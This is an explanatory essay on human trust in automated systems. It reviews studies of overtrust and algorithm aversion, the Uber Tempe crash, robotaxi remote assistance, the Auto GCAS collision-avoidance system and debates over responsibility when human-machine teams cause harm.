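In the best-known experiment on overtrust in robots, Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide volunteers to a meeting room, and later set off a smoke alarm and filled the corridor with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot towards an exit they didn't know instead of leaving the way they had come in. Half had watched the same robot navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

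This striking and well-known result is open to more than one interpretation. Some participants may have suspected that the fire was staged, or assumed that a university would not let a robot lead them into danger. They would then have been trusting the experimenters at least as much as the robot. Following the robot also did participants no harm.

Holbrook and colleagues later raised the imagined stakes in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024) by asking people in a simulated drone mission to identify targets as enemies or civilians and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decisions in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. Some deference was understandable, because they were not trained drone crews and the images were hard to judge, but they gave a great deal of weight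 to advice that contained no information.

Professionals make similar mistakes. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes an experiment with 25 pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots missed 55% of the problems that the automation failed to flag, such as a wrongly loaded altitude. They all shut down an engine after a false fire alert, although the other engine readings were normal. More experienced pilots were less likely to detect the automation's failures.

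The first result is better evidence of overtrust than the second, because a pilot could distrust the alarm and still act on it. If ignoring a real fire is 100 times as bad as shutting down a healthy engine, a pilot should shut the engine down whenever the chance of a fire exceeds about 1%. If the pilots made a mistake, it was not using the other readings to revise that chance.

Overtrust can contribute to fatal accidents, though they seldom have a single cause. In April 2003 a US Patriot missile-defence system in Iraq misclassified a Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired a few seconds later and killed the pilot. Investigators partly blamed "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". Konaev and colleagues trace that trust to the army's air-defence culture and to training that gave operators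 too little practice in telling friendly aircraft from missiles. But because the order was only to prepare the launchers, the crew may also have misunderstood what the system would do next, an error that a sceptical crew could have made too.

*Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) gives the example of drivers who fell asleep or looked at their phones while using Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires constant supervision. Videos of such drivers show that overtrust happens, but not how common it is, because people rarely post videos of drivers paying attention.

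### Algorithm aversion

People can also depend on machines too little. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) summarises experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which participants chose between a human forecaster and an algorithm. Many preferred the human even after seeing the algorithm make better forecasts. Participants also lost confidence faster when the algorithm made a mistake than when a person did. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

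Overtrust and undertrust can follow one another in the same person. Konaev and colleagues report that users often approach intelligent software with high expectations, then overcorrect when it makes an error and rate it as less reliable than it is. Users who had been told to expect one error in ten would learn almost nothing from seeing one, so they would have less reason to give up on the machine than users who believed it was perfect.

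In a later study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. That may help with forecasts, where a small adjustment does little damage. Giving people similar control over a moving machine is riskier, since a driver who grabs the wheel to feel involved could cause the crash the machine was avoiding.

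### Do troops distrust drones?

The most disputed evidence of undertrust comes from the US military. In 2014 and early 2015, Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed about 450 personnel, including joint terminal attack controllers, who direct air strikes from the ground, and observers who help them. They asked whether respondents would prefer a crewed aircraft or a drone in various situations. Almost 90% preferred the crewed aircraft when the enemy was close and the risk of hitting friendly troops was high. A critique in War on the Rocks cites a figure of 63% for situations that were dangerous to both the aircrew and the troops. Respondents wanted pilots with "skin in the game", meaning some share of the danger.

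Macdonald and Schneider (2018), in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it. They expected experience to increase trust but found little evidence that it did. On average, only 20% of the strikes respondents had directed involved drones. Respondents who had used drones for a larger share of their strikes preferred them slightly more often, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.308). Those who had talked more with drone crews also preferred drones more (p = 0.115). Neither result was statistically significant, but the tests don't rule out a real effect.

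Askonas and Howard (2018) began the dispute in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*. Nine military writers, several of them Predator or Reaper pilots, replied at greater length in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018). They objected to the survey's sample because the observers were not certified to direct strikes and about half of the Marine controllers were aircrew from crewed aircraft. The researchers had also found respondents through other respondents, which can fill a survey with people who know and agree with each other.

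Anderson and colleagues mainly argued, however, that controllers had used drones constantly. During fighting in the Libyan city of Sirte, over 70% of Reaper strikes were so close to friendly troops that the ground commander had to accept the danger explicitly. Some landed within 25 metres. In Manbij, Syria, Predators and Reapers fired more than 300 missiles, about 40% of all coalition strikes there. They argue that if trust means willingness to use a weapon, these controllers plainly trusted drones.

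The strike record is strong evidence of reliance under real danger, but it doesn't establish how the controllers felt. A controller may call in a Reaper because it is already overhead, or because its small missile is less likely to hit nearby troops than a fighter's bomb, and still wish for a pilot in the cockpit. Much of the fighting also came after the survey, so opinions could have changed. Anderson and colleagues fairly object that the survey offered a choice between aircraft that controllers often used together, but they also had a professional interest in the drones' reputation.

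Neither side's evidence establishes undertrust. That would require comparing how well crewed aircraft and drones performed in the same situations, and Macdonald and Schneider say they did not try to find out whether the controllers' perceptions were accurate. If drones were worse at some tasks in 2014, perhaps because of poor radios or undertrained crews, a preference for crewed aircraft was well calibrated. CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018) accepts that the drones of the time had important limitations, but rejects the conclusion that the military should reconsider its commitment to them.

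The survey also provides little evidence about autonomy, because a human crew flies a Reaper by remote control and talks to the controller by radio. A controller who distrusts the Reaper may be doubting its distant crew, whereas a controller working with an uncrewed wingman would have to depend on software.

### Explanations

Explanations can help people understand a machine, but it is less clear that they produce the right amount of trust, as designers often hope. Konaev and colleagues describe experiments with a simulated robotic mule that accompanied a squad of soldiers. Participants understood it best when it displayed its intention, its reasoning and the expected result. But people can understand a robot's plan without noticing that the plan is wrong, and Scharowski concludes in a doctoral dissertation that the evidence is inconclusive on whether explanations raise trust at all.

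More trust would not necessarily be an improvement. Suppose an explanation makes supervisor B accept an extra 20% of good proposals and an extra 20% of bad ones. Under-reliance falls from 30% to 10%, but over-reliance rises from 10% to 30%. B is more trusting but no better at telling safe crossings from unsafe ones. Bansal, Wu and colleagues found this pattern in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). Explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

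In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the human or the AI alone. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. The experiments covered very different tasks, so some explanations may still help, particularly those that let a person check the AI's answer quickly. For example, highlighting the cars a robot has detected helps its supervisor spot any it missed, whereas displaying only "path clear" does not.

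### Confidence displays

The results for displays of confidence are mixed. In the robotic-mule experiments, adding information about uncertainty did not increase trust further, but other studies cited by Konaev and colleagues found that such information made machines seem more trustworthy and improved joint performance.

*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the wording of a language model's explanations affects how accurate people think its answers are. Participants estimated how likely the answers were to be correct. They overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations, and longer explanations increased their confidence even when the answers were no better. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, participants estimated its accuracy more closely and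 were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In the study, displaying the machine's confidence improved resolution as well as average trust, which is encouraging. But this works only if the confidence is informative. A delivery robot that has failed to detect a car may report high confidence that the road is clear, and showing this to the supervisor would make an error more likely. Participants also had as long as they liked to read a sentence, while a supervisor may have two seconds.

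### Training

Explaining an automated system to people in advance can keep their trust steady through an event that would otherwise reduce it. In *The more you know*, Kraus et al. (2019) measured trust repeatedly during automated drives in a simulator. Trust rose as the drive went on, dropped when the car malfunctioned and recovered after more driving without errors. A request for the driver to take over also reduced trust temporarily, but not among participants who had received fuller information about the system beforehand and so could recognise the request as normal operation.

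Training has a less consistent record. According to Konaev and colleagues, it can make people less complacent by teaching them how reliable a machine is, but familiarity can also lead to over-reliance. A 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Doctors who received only correct advice from a language model scored 85% on a set of diagnoses, while those who received deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73%. Training didn't prevent the errors from lowering scores, but the trial can't show whether it reduced their effect, because every doctor was trained.

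Practice with failures may work better than general instruction. Horowitz and colleagues note that the army began to train Patriot crews on similar scenarios after the 2003 shootdowns. TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen* reports the view that pilots must fly with uncrewed wingmen to trust them, much as they learn to trust a human wingman made predictable by training. Flying together will improve the calibration of pilots' trust only if the exercises include the conditions in which the machine performs badly, because otherwise pilots may conclude that it always works.

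### Laboratory trust and real stakes

Participants in most of these experiments risked little. Trust requires vulnerability by Lee and See's definition, but a person reading a paragraph about a self-driving car has nothing to lose. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, a survey of experimental methods, found that studies did not fully include vulnerability, positive expectations and attitude, which theories of trust require. Some studies may have measured something other than trust, such as a guess about accuracy. The 2025 validation studies of the Jian scale have a similar limitation because they predicted people's stated intentions rather than their behavior.

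The direction of the resulting error is hard to predict. Real danger could make people check more carefully, or stress and lack of time could make them defer to the machine. In the evacuation experiment, the researchers tried to create fear but could not ethically create danger.

Field studies partly answer the objection that reliance grows only because experiments are harmless. Researchers from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month of ordinary driving. Those with a system that helped to steer were more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention at the end of the month as at the start, even though they were risking their own safety. But the researchers observed behaviour, and drivers may look away because they are bored as well as because they trust the system. Other researchers have followed fighter pilots' trust in automatic ground-collision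 avoidance while it was in service.

Remote supervision would be a good place to collect stronger evidence, because the operator's computer already records each proposal and response. A company could ask supervisors to rate their trust briefly at the start of a shift, and later check the video to see which proposals were safe. It could compare supervisors with different workloads, or give a new display to a randomly chosen half of them. Unsafe proposals are rare, so collecting enough of them would take months, but the error rates would come from people whose decisions could hurt someone.

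## Risks that arise between the human and the machine

Many safety plans count on a person to catch what the machine gets wrong, and it seems obvious that two checks are better than one. In practice, the benefit depends on how often the person catches the machine's mistakes and how often they spoil something the machine was doing correctly:

chance of failure = (m × h) + ((1 − m) × s)

Here m is the share of hazards that the machine mishandles, h is the share of those that the person also misses, and s is the share of correctly handled hazards in which the person steps in and causes a failure.

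Suppose that the machine mishandles 1 hazard in 100, and that an attentive person driving alone would also miss 1 in 100. If the person watches the machine as carefully as they would drive, the two rates can be multiplied, and the team fails once in 10,000 hazards. If they look away a third of the time, they miss about 34% of the machine's mistakes (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/100), and the team fails about 34 times in 10,000. That is still safer than the machine or the attentive driver alone, each of which would fail 100 times, but it is about 34 times the failure rate of a team whose human watches carefully.

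Harmful interventions can cancel even this benefit. In the example, the supervisor does more harm than good if their interventions spoil the response to more than about one in 150 of the hazards the machine would have handled correctly. If the machine mishandled only 1 hazard in 10,000, the limit would be about one in 15,000. A supervisor is therefore most useful when the machine is mediocre, and can easily make results worse when it is very good.

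### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and its cabin camera:

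| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Changes to unknown object, not moving | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Changes to vehicle, not moving | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Still vehicle, now travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
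| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Changes to bicycle, not moving | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Still bicycle, now travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Changes to unknown object, partly in the car's path; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Changes to bicycle, fully in the car's path; too late to steer around it; one-second pause in braking begins | Looking down |
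| 1 | Pause continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Pause ends; sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off because the operator has taken the wheel | Steers left at 39 mph |

The software detected Herzberg in good time but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Every time its classification of her changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been. It then treated her as stationary, or as traffic moving along the next lane, and did not predict that she would enter the car's path.

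Uber had programmed the pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car did not alert her when it began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision when the pause ended, the software would only slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the impact. At the start of the pause, the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact. Braking from there at the software's limit of 0.71 g would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph, if the brakes had reached that deceleration immediately.

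The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, and *Trust and communication in human-machine teaming* (2022) also describes her as looking at a tablet, but the tablet's log shows no interaction in the last 19 minutes before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond.

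Uber had also removed other protections. It switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with this braking on, assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. In autumn 2017 Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, including Cruise, used two.

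Uber also had reason to know that operators used their phones. In the 11 months to February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule and dismissed nine of them. But supervisors rarely reviewed the cabin videos, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors, though prosecutors later charged only the operator.

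In Tempe, the software paused to give the operator time to act, but the operator was relying on the software to drive. Multiplying the software's failure rate by an alert driver's would have left out this interaction. When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car, removed the pause, kept the Volvo's automatic braking on and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds.

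### Watching for rare failures

The operator broke a clear rule, but poor monitoring is also predictable. Psychologists have studied it since Norman Mackworth published his experiments in 1948, and *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews this research. Mackworth's participants watched for small, occasional signals and missed more of them after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on their performance reduced or removed this decline in detection, but urging them to pay attention had no effect.

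Estimates of the size and speed of the decline in vigilance vary with the task. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a 15% fall in detection over 30 minutes of monotonous work. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the decline typically occurs within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15 minutes.

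Klein and Feltmate describe three possible reasons for the extra misses. Observers may become worse at telling a signal from its background, want more certainty before they report one, or stop looking. Researchers still disagree about how much each contributes. The right remedy depends on the reason, since a clearer display can help observers who are still looking but not those who have stopped.

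*Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* reports that people respond more slowly to rare targets and miss more of them, and that both effects grow over time. Many of the classic experiments presented about 30 signals an hour, whereas the supervisor of a good machine may wait weeks for a serious failure, so the laboratory figures probably understate the problem. The Tempe operator started her programme before the car reached a public road, so 30 minutes of boredom can't explain her behaviour. She had completed the same route in automated mode 73 times, and months of uneventful trips may have contributed. The NTSB calls this automation complacency and notes that it increases as the automation improves.

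A device that only checks whether someone is awake is a weak remedy for inattention. Many trains have a pedal or button that the driver must press regularly. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) explains that drivers can learn to do this by habit even when they are no longer following what is happening. With a camera that tracks the driver's eyes, it is harder for a driver to look away from the road undetected, though people can look at a road without thinking about it.

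### How long a takeover takes

Even an alert person needs time to take control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on cars that drive themselves until they reach their limits and then ask the driver to take over. It defines takeover time as the time between that request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. One analysis of 520 cases found an average of 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 65 mph, a car travels about 260 feet in 2.72 seconds.

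Test drivers took over faster, in 1.14 seconds on average, in 1,143 real cases reported by four manufacturers. They expect trouble and so are probably quicker than ordinary owners, which makes this figure a poor guide to how quickly the public will take over.

An average takeover time also doesn't show how slow the slowest drivers are. In one experiment in the review, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.79. Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. If the times in this experiment followed a lognormal distribution, a common model for such data, about 18% of drivers would need more than 5 seconds and 5% would need more than 7. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that collisions occur in this tail. They add that takeover time doesn't measure how well the person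 then drives.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, associates slower takeovers with handheld devices and visual tasks, and faster ones with requests that drivers can hear or feel. Liang and colleagues found that takeovers go better when drivers get somewhat more notice than they need but worse when they get far too much, partly because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

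The driving automation in many cars on sale today needs constant supervision and may give no takeover request. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads, and analyses 6,206 in which the driver was simply staying in lane or following traffic. When drivers braked or steered, 65.6% had begun before the system switched off.

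In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at switch-off. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it shrinks, so a 60-foot gap shrinking by 20 feet per second gives 3 seconds. In 78.5% of these cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest 1.2 seconds after switch-off.

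The drivers did not necessarily make things worse. People intervene because the gap is shrinking, and it keeps shrinking until the brakes take effect. Nobody knows what the system would have done if the drivers had left it on. The recordings also contain only takeovers, so they can't show how often drivers failed to react. Because the danger is often greatest during the handover, a car should keep its collision warning and emergency braking active throughout.

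The hardest case is a silent failure, in which the car misses a hazard and gives no warning. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested displays for this situation with 48 people in a simulator. One display outlined every object the car had detected, so a pedestrian without an outline was one the car had missed. Another showed the car's planned path. Drivers understood the situation best with the outlines, but the planned path built the most trust. A manufacturer that chose the display its customers trusted most could therefore choose the less protective one.

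Supervision also gives people less practice at the skills they need in an emergency. Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots still handled the controls fairly well, but had more difficulty tracking their position without the map display and recognising instrument failures. Drivers may lose similar skills if software drives all the easy miles and hands back control only in difficult moments.

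### Remote assistance for driverless cars

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over, so companies employ remote agents to advise it. Waymo (2026) reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026. Its school-bus recall two months earlier covered 3,067 cars, which suggests roughly one agent for every 44 cars. This ratio is only an estimate because the fleet was growing and not every car is on the road at once.

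At that ratio, all the agents would be busy all the time if each car needed 82 seconds of help an hour (3,600 ÷ 44). Outsiders cannot tell how close the companies come to this limit. All seven developers that Senator Edward J. Markey asked refused to say how often their vehicles need help, according to his office's spring 2026 report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The backlog during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025 shows that demand for help can exceed the supply of agents.

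The developers also gave Markey these figures for the one-way delay between vehicle and agent. A dash means the senator's report gives no figure.

| Company | Typical delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 | – |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 to the agent, 80 back | – |
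| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | – | – |

How much these delays matter depends on what the agent does. A car travelling at 35 mph covers 13 feet in 250 milliseconds, so a delay of that length would matter much more to someone steering it than to someone advising a stopped car. Waymo's agents do not drive, although some in the US can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph. Waymo had used that function only in training, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla lets its staff drive cars remotely at up to 10 mph, so its failure to disclose its delay is more worrying.

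The best-documented error was a remote agent's wrong answer, and it had no obvious connection with delay. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026, the first vehicle to do so. The car then sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", which set the car moving again, and it passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

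This mistake came from an American centre, although Markey's report emphasises Waymo's agents in the Philippines. About half of Waymo's agents work there, and they need a local driving licence but not an American one, which may be a weakness.

All seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Aurora writes, in a letter released by Markey's office, that its truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. That protects against an agent who tells a truck to drive into a wall it can see. It protects much less when the vehicle asks for help because its software can't interpret the scene, since the software then has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. An agent who expects the car to catch mistakes may also answer less carefully. It would help to send unclear questions about school buses to two agents, without showing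 the second the first one's answer, and to keep the car still unless they agree.

Remote staff also do useful work that has nothing to do with driving. The NTSB reports that an agent called the emergency services after the Santa Monica collision and later directed the car to the kerb. Removing the agents to avoid their mistakes would also remove this help.

### An uncrewed wingman

Military teams divide the work differently. In December 2025, Boeing reported that an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed wingman developed with the Royal Australian Air Force, had destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile. A crewed fighter tracked the target and shared the data, and an operator aboard a radar aircraft supervised the MQ-28 and authorised the shot. In a trial earlier that year, one operator in the same type of radar aircraft controlled two MQ-28s and a simulated third.

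These trials show that crewed and uncrewed aircraft can pass information and authority to each other in flight. They provide little evidence about whether the operator would catch a mistake, because everyone was expecting the missile shot and nobody had to notice a rare error after hours of routine flying. One success in one attempt is also consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 5%. A better test would plant an occasional wrong target among many correct ones and record how often the operator refused to authorise the shot, first while supervising one aircraft and then three.

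### When the machine corrects the pilot

A machine can also protect a person. Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they lose consciousness, become disoriented or fixate on a target. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of the aircraft to prevent these crashes.

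The system uses GPS to locate the aircraft and compares its projected path with a digital map of the terrain. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system starts a recovery at the last instant. It levels the wings, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. Air Combat Command describes a design rule that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision, because interrupting low-level manoeuvres would itself be dangerous and pilots would switch the system off.

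Uber's engineers worried about false alarms too, and both systems wait before they act. Uber's software paused for a fixed time and then did not brake hard if it was too late to avoid the collision, whereas Auto GCAS waits only as long as it can still recover the aircraft. Auto GCAS also has an easier task, because terrain does not move and pilots almost never intend to hit it.

By late 2024, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credited the automatic ground collision avoidance system with 12 saves and 13 surviving pilots. Counting a save means judging that the pilot would otherwise have crashed, which is hard to doubt when the pilot was unconscious. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who blacked out under high g-forces and survived because of the system. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of deaths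 from such crashes in the F-16. This is an estimate of capability, and confirming it would require the number of equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway as well as the number of saves.

The system is a good safeguard largely because it and the pilot fail for different reasons. A pilot's blackout doesn't affect the terrain map, but boredom, darkness or a busy road may affect a driver just when the software is performing poorly.

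Pilots came to trust the system through testing and then experience. Before the Air Force fitted it to its F-16s, a test team flew 141 hours with about 1,600 automatic recoveries, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016), by Lyons and colleagues, found that test pilots' trust depended on whether the system avoided needless activations, recovered the aircraft much as a pilot would and had been shown to be reliable.

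Installation of Auto-GCAS began in September 2014, and the system saved two pilots within four months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Ho, Sadler and colleagues interviewed operational F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017). News of saves strengthened the pilots' trust, but they kept some healthy scepticism. The researchers also found that a display that warned of an approaching automatic recovery could change how pilots flew. If pilots used it to fly closer to the ground, they would lose some of the safety gain.

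### Trust in both directions

Auto GCAS puts into practice the idea that a machine should step in when a person fails. Lawless complains that most discussion of human-machine teams overlooks this idea. In 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner deliberately flew it into a mountain, killing everyone aboard. The autopilot followed his instructions to descend. In 2023 a pilot ejected from an F-35, which flew on for about 60 miles with nobody in control. Lawless concludes that trust in a team has to be mutual.

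*Trust and communication in human-machine teaming* argues instead that trust in these teams is usually one-sided, because a machine has no knowledge of trust in the human sense. The disagreement is partly about words. A machine with nothing at stake can still estimate whether the pilot is conscious or whether a command will end in a crash, and its designers can decide how it may respond. "Checking in both directions" would describe Lawless's proposal more accurately, and the case for the proposal doesn't depend on whether machines can trust.

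A machine that can override people can create a hazard of its own. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that pushed the nose down automatically when a sensor indicated that the aircraft might stall. On two flights, in 2018 and 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor triggered the software repeatedly. The pilots could not regain control, and the crashes killed 346 people. A crew needs to be able to switch off an override that malfunctions, but this would also let a suicidal pilot disable it.

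Suppose that a pilot deliberately crashes one airliner flight in 100 million, and that an override would always prevent this. If the override also activated wrongly on one flight in a million, and one in 50 of those activations led to a crash, it would cause two crashes for every one it prevented. It would have to activate wrongly on fewer than one flight in 2 million to save lives overall. It would also have to distinguish a deliberate crash from an emergency landing in a field, where the pilots have good reason to fly towards the ground away from any runway.

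## Responsibility and blame when a team causes harm

Even when investigators can explain exactly how a crash happened, people will still ask who should be held responsible. The answer affects how they judge the risk. A pedestrian who expects a robotaxi company to pay for any injury has less to lose than one who expects a long dispute between the company, its software supplier and a remote helper. Expecting to pay also gives the company a reason to prevent injuries.

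*People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*, from the Society for Risk Analysis, describes experiments led by Peng Liu of Tianjin University. Participants judged an invented crash more severe and less acceptable when the automation caused it than when a human driver did. This was true whether the crash injured or killed someone.

### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

Causal responsibility means having contributed to the harm, as a worn tyre can contribute to a crash. Moral responsibility means deserving blame, which normally requires that a person could have known what might happen and prevented it. Legal responsibility determines whom a court can punish or order to pay.

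Causing harm, being legally liable for it and deserving blame for it often do not go together. In Tempe, Uber's self-driving software contributed to Elaine Herzberg's death, but no court can fine software. An employer may have to pay for an employee's careless driving even if its managers did nothing wrong. Someone who sees a delivery robot trap a wheelchair user and walks past may deserve blame without having broken any law.

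*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a psychological model of how people blame others for unintended harm. Under this model, people consider whether someone caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to prevent it. Ability to prevent harm is partly a matter of fact, so anyone who blames a supervisor for failing to take over within one second is probably mistaken about what a person can do.

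### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is morally responsible. This is the responsibility gap, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are morally responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control its behaviour.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on its experience, so its makers and operators cannot fully foresee or control it.
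3. They are therefore not responsible for some of the harm it does.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either, because it cannot deserve blame.
5. Nobody is morally responsible for that harm.

In 2007, Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons and added the premise that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each wrongful killing. Sparrow argued that the programmer may have warned that the weapon could choose unexpected targets, that the commander did not choose the target, and that punishing a machine that cannot suffer is pointless. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong because none of the three could fairly be held responsible.

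Critics usually attack the first premise. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a street cannot foresee whom it will bite, but is plainly responsible for the bite. Similarly, a company that deploys a robot after tests show it will injure one pedestrian in every 10 million crossings does not know who will be hurt, but it chose to expose people to that risk. The official who accepts a military system's residual risk can likewise be held responsible for that decision. Kuennen (2023), in *Developing Leaders of Character for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, argues that legal, ethical and practical precedent places responsibility for military AI with commissioned officers.

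This reply works well for dangers that someone knew about or should have looked for, but less well when a careful developer meets a kind of failure that nobody had imagined. Perhaps nobody deserves blame then, just as nobody does when a healthy driver has a first seizure at the wheel. Insurance can still compensate the victim, so there can be legal responsibility even when nobody is morally responsible. Sparrow's argument is harder to answer in this way, because compensation does not satisfy the demand that someone be held accountable for a killing.

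### The prosecution of the Uber operator

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries more that the wrong person will be blamed than that nobody will. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) summarises her idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which human operators take a disproportionate share of the blame for an automated system's failure despite having limited control over it. In Elish's metaphor, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside.

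After the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors declined to charge the company. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was charged with negligent homicide and pleaded not guilty, as DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reported. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

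The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyers said she had been looking at Uber's messaging program on a work phone while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. They also argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by leaving her without a second employee. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide which account of the phones was correct.

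The case fits half of Elish's claim well, because the only person to face criminal charges was the one closest to the crash, although people at Uber had decided, with months to think about it, to switch off the Volvo's automatic braking and halve the crew. It is less clear whether Vasquez was blamed for more than she could control. An attentive operator would have had time to react, so she had a real chance to prevent the death. But if her lawyers' account of the work phone was true, her job helped to distract her.

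Uber did face some consequences, since Arizona's governor banned its tests. One notorious case is also not enough to show how prosecutors usually behave, but Newsday describes a similar one. In December 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California and killed two people, and prosecutors also charged the driver, in this case with vehicular manslaughter.

### When the human and the machine both err

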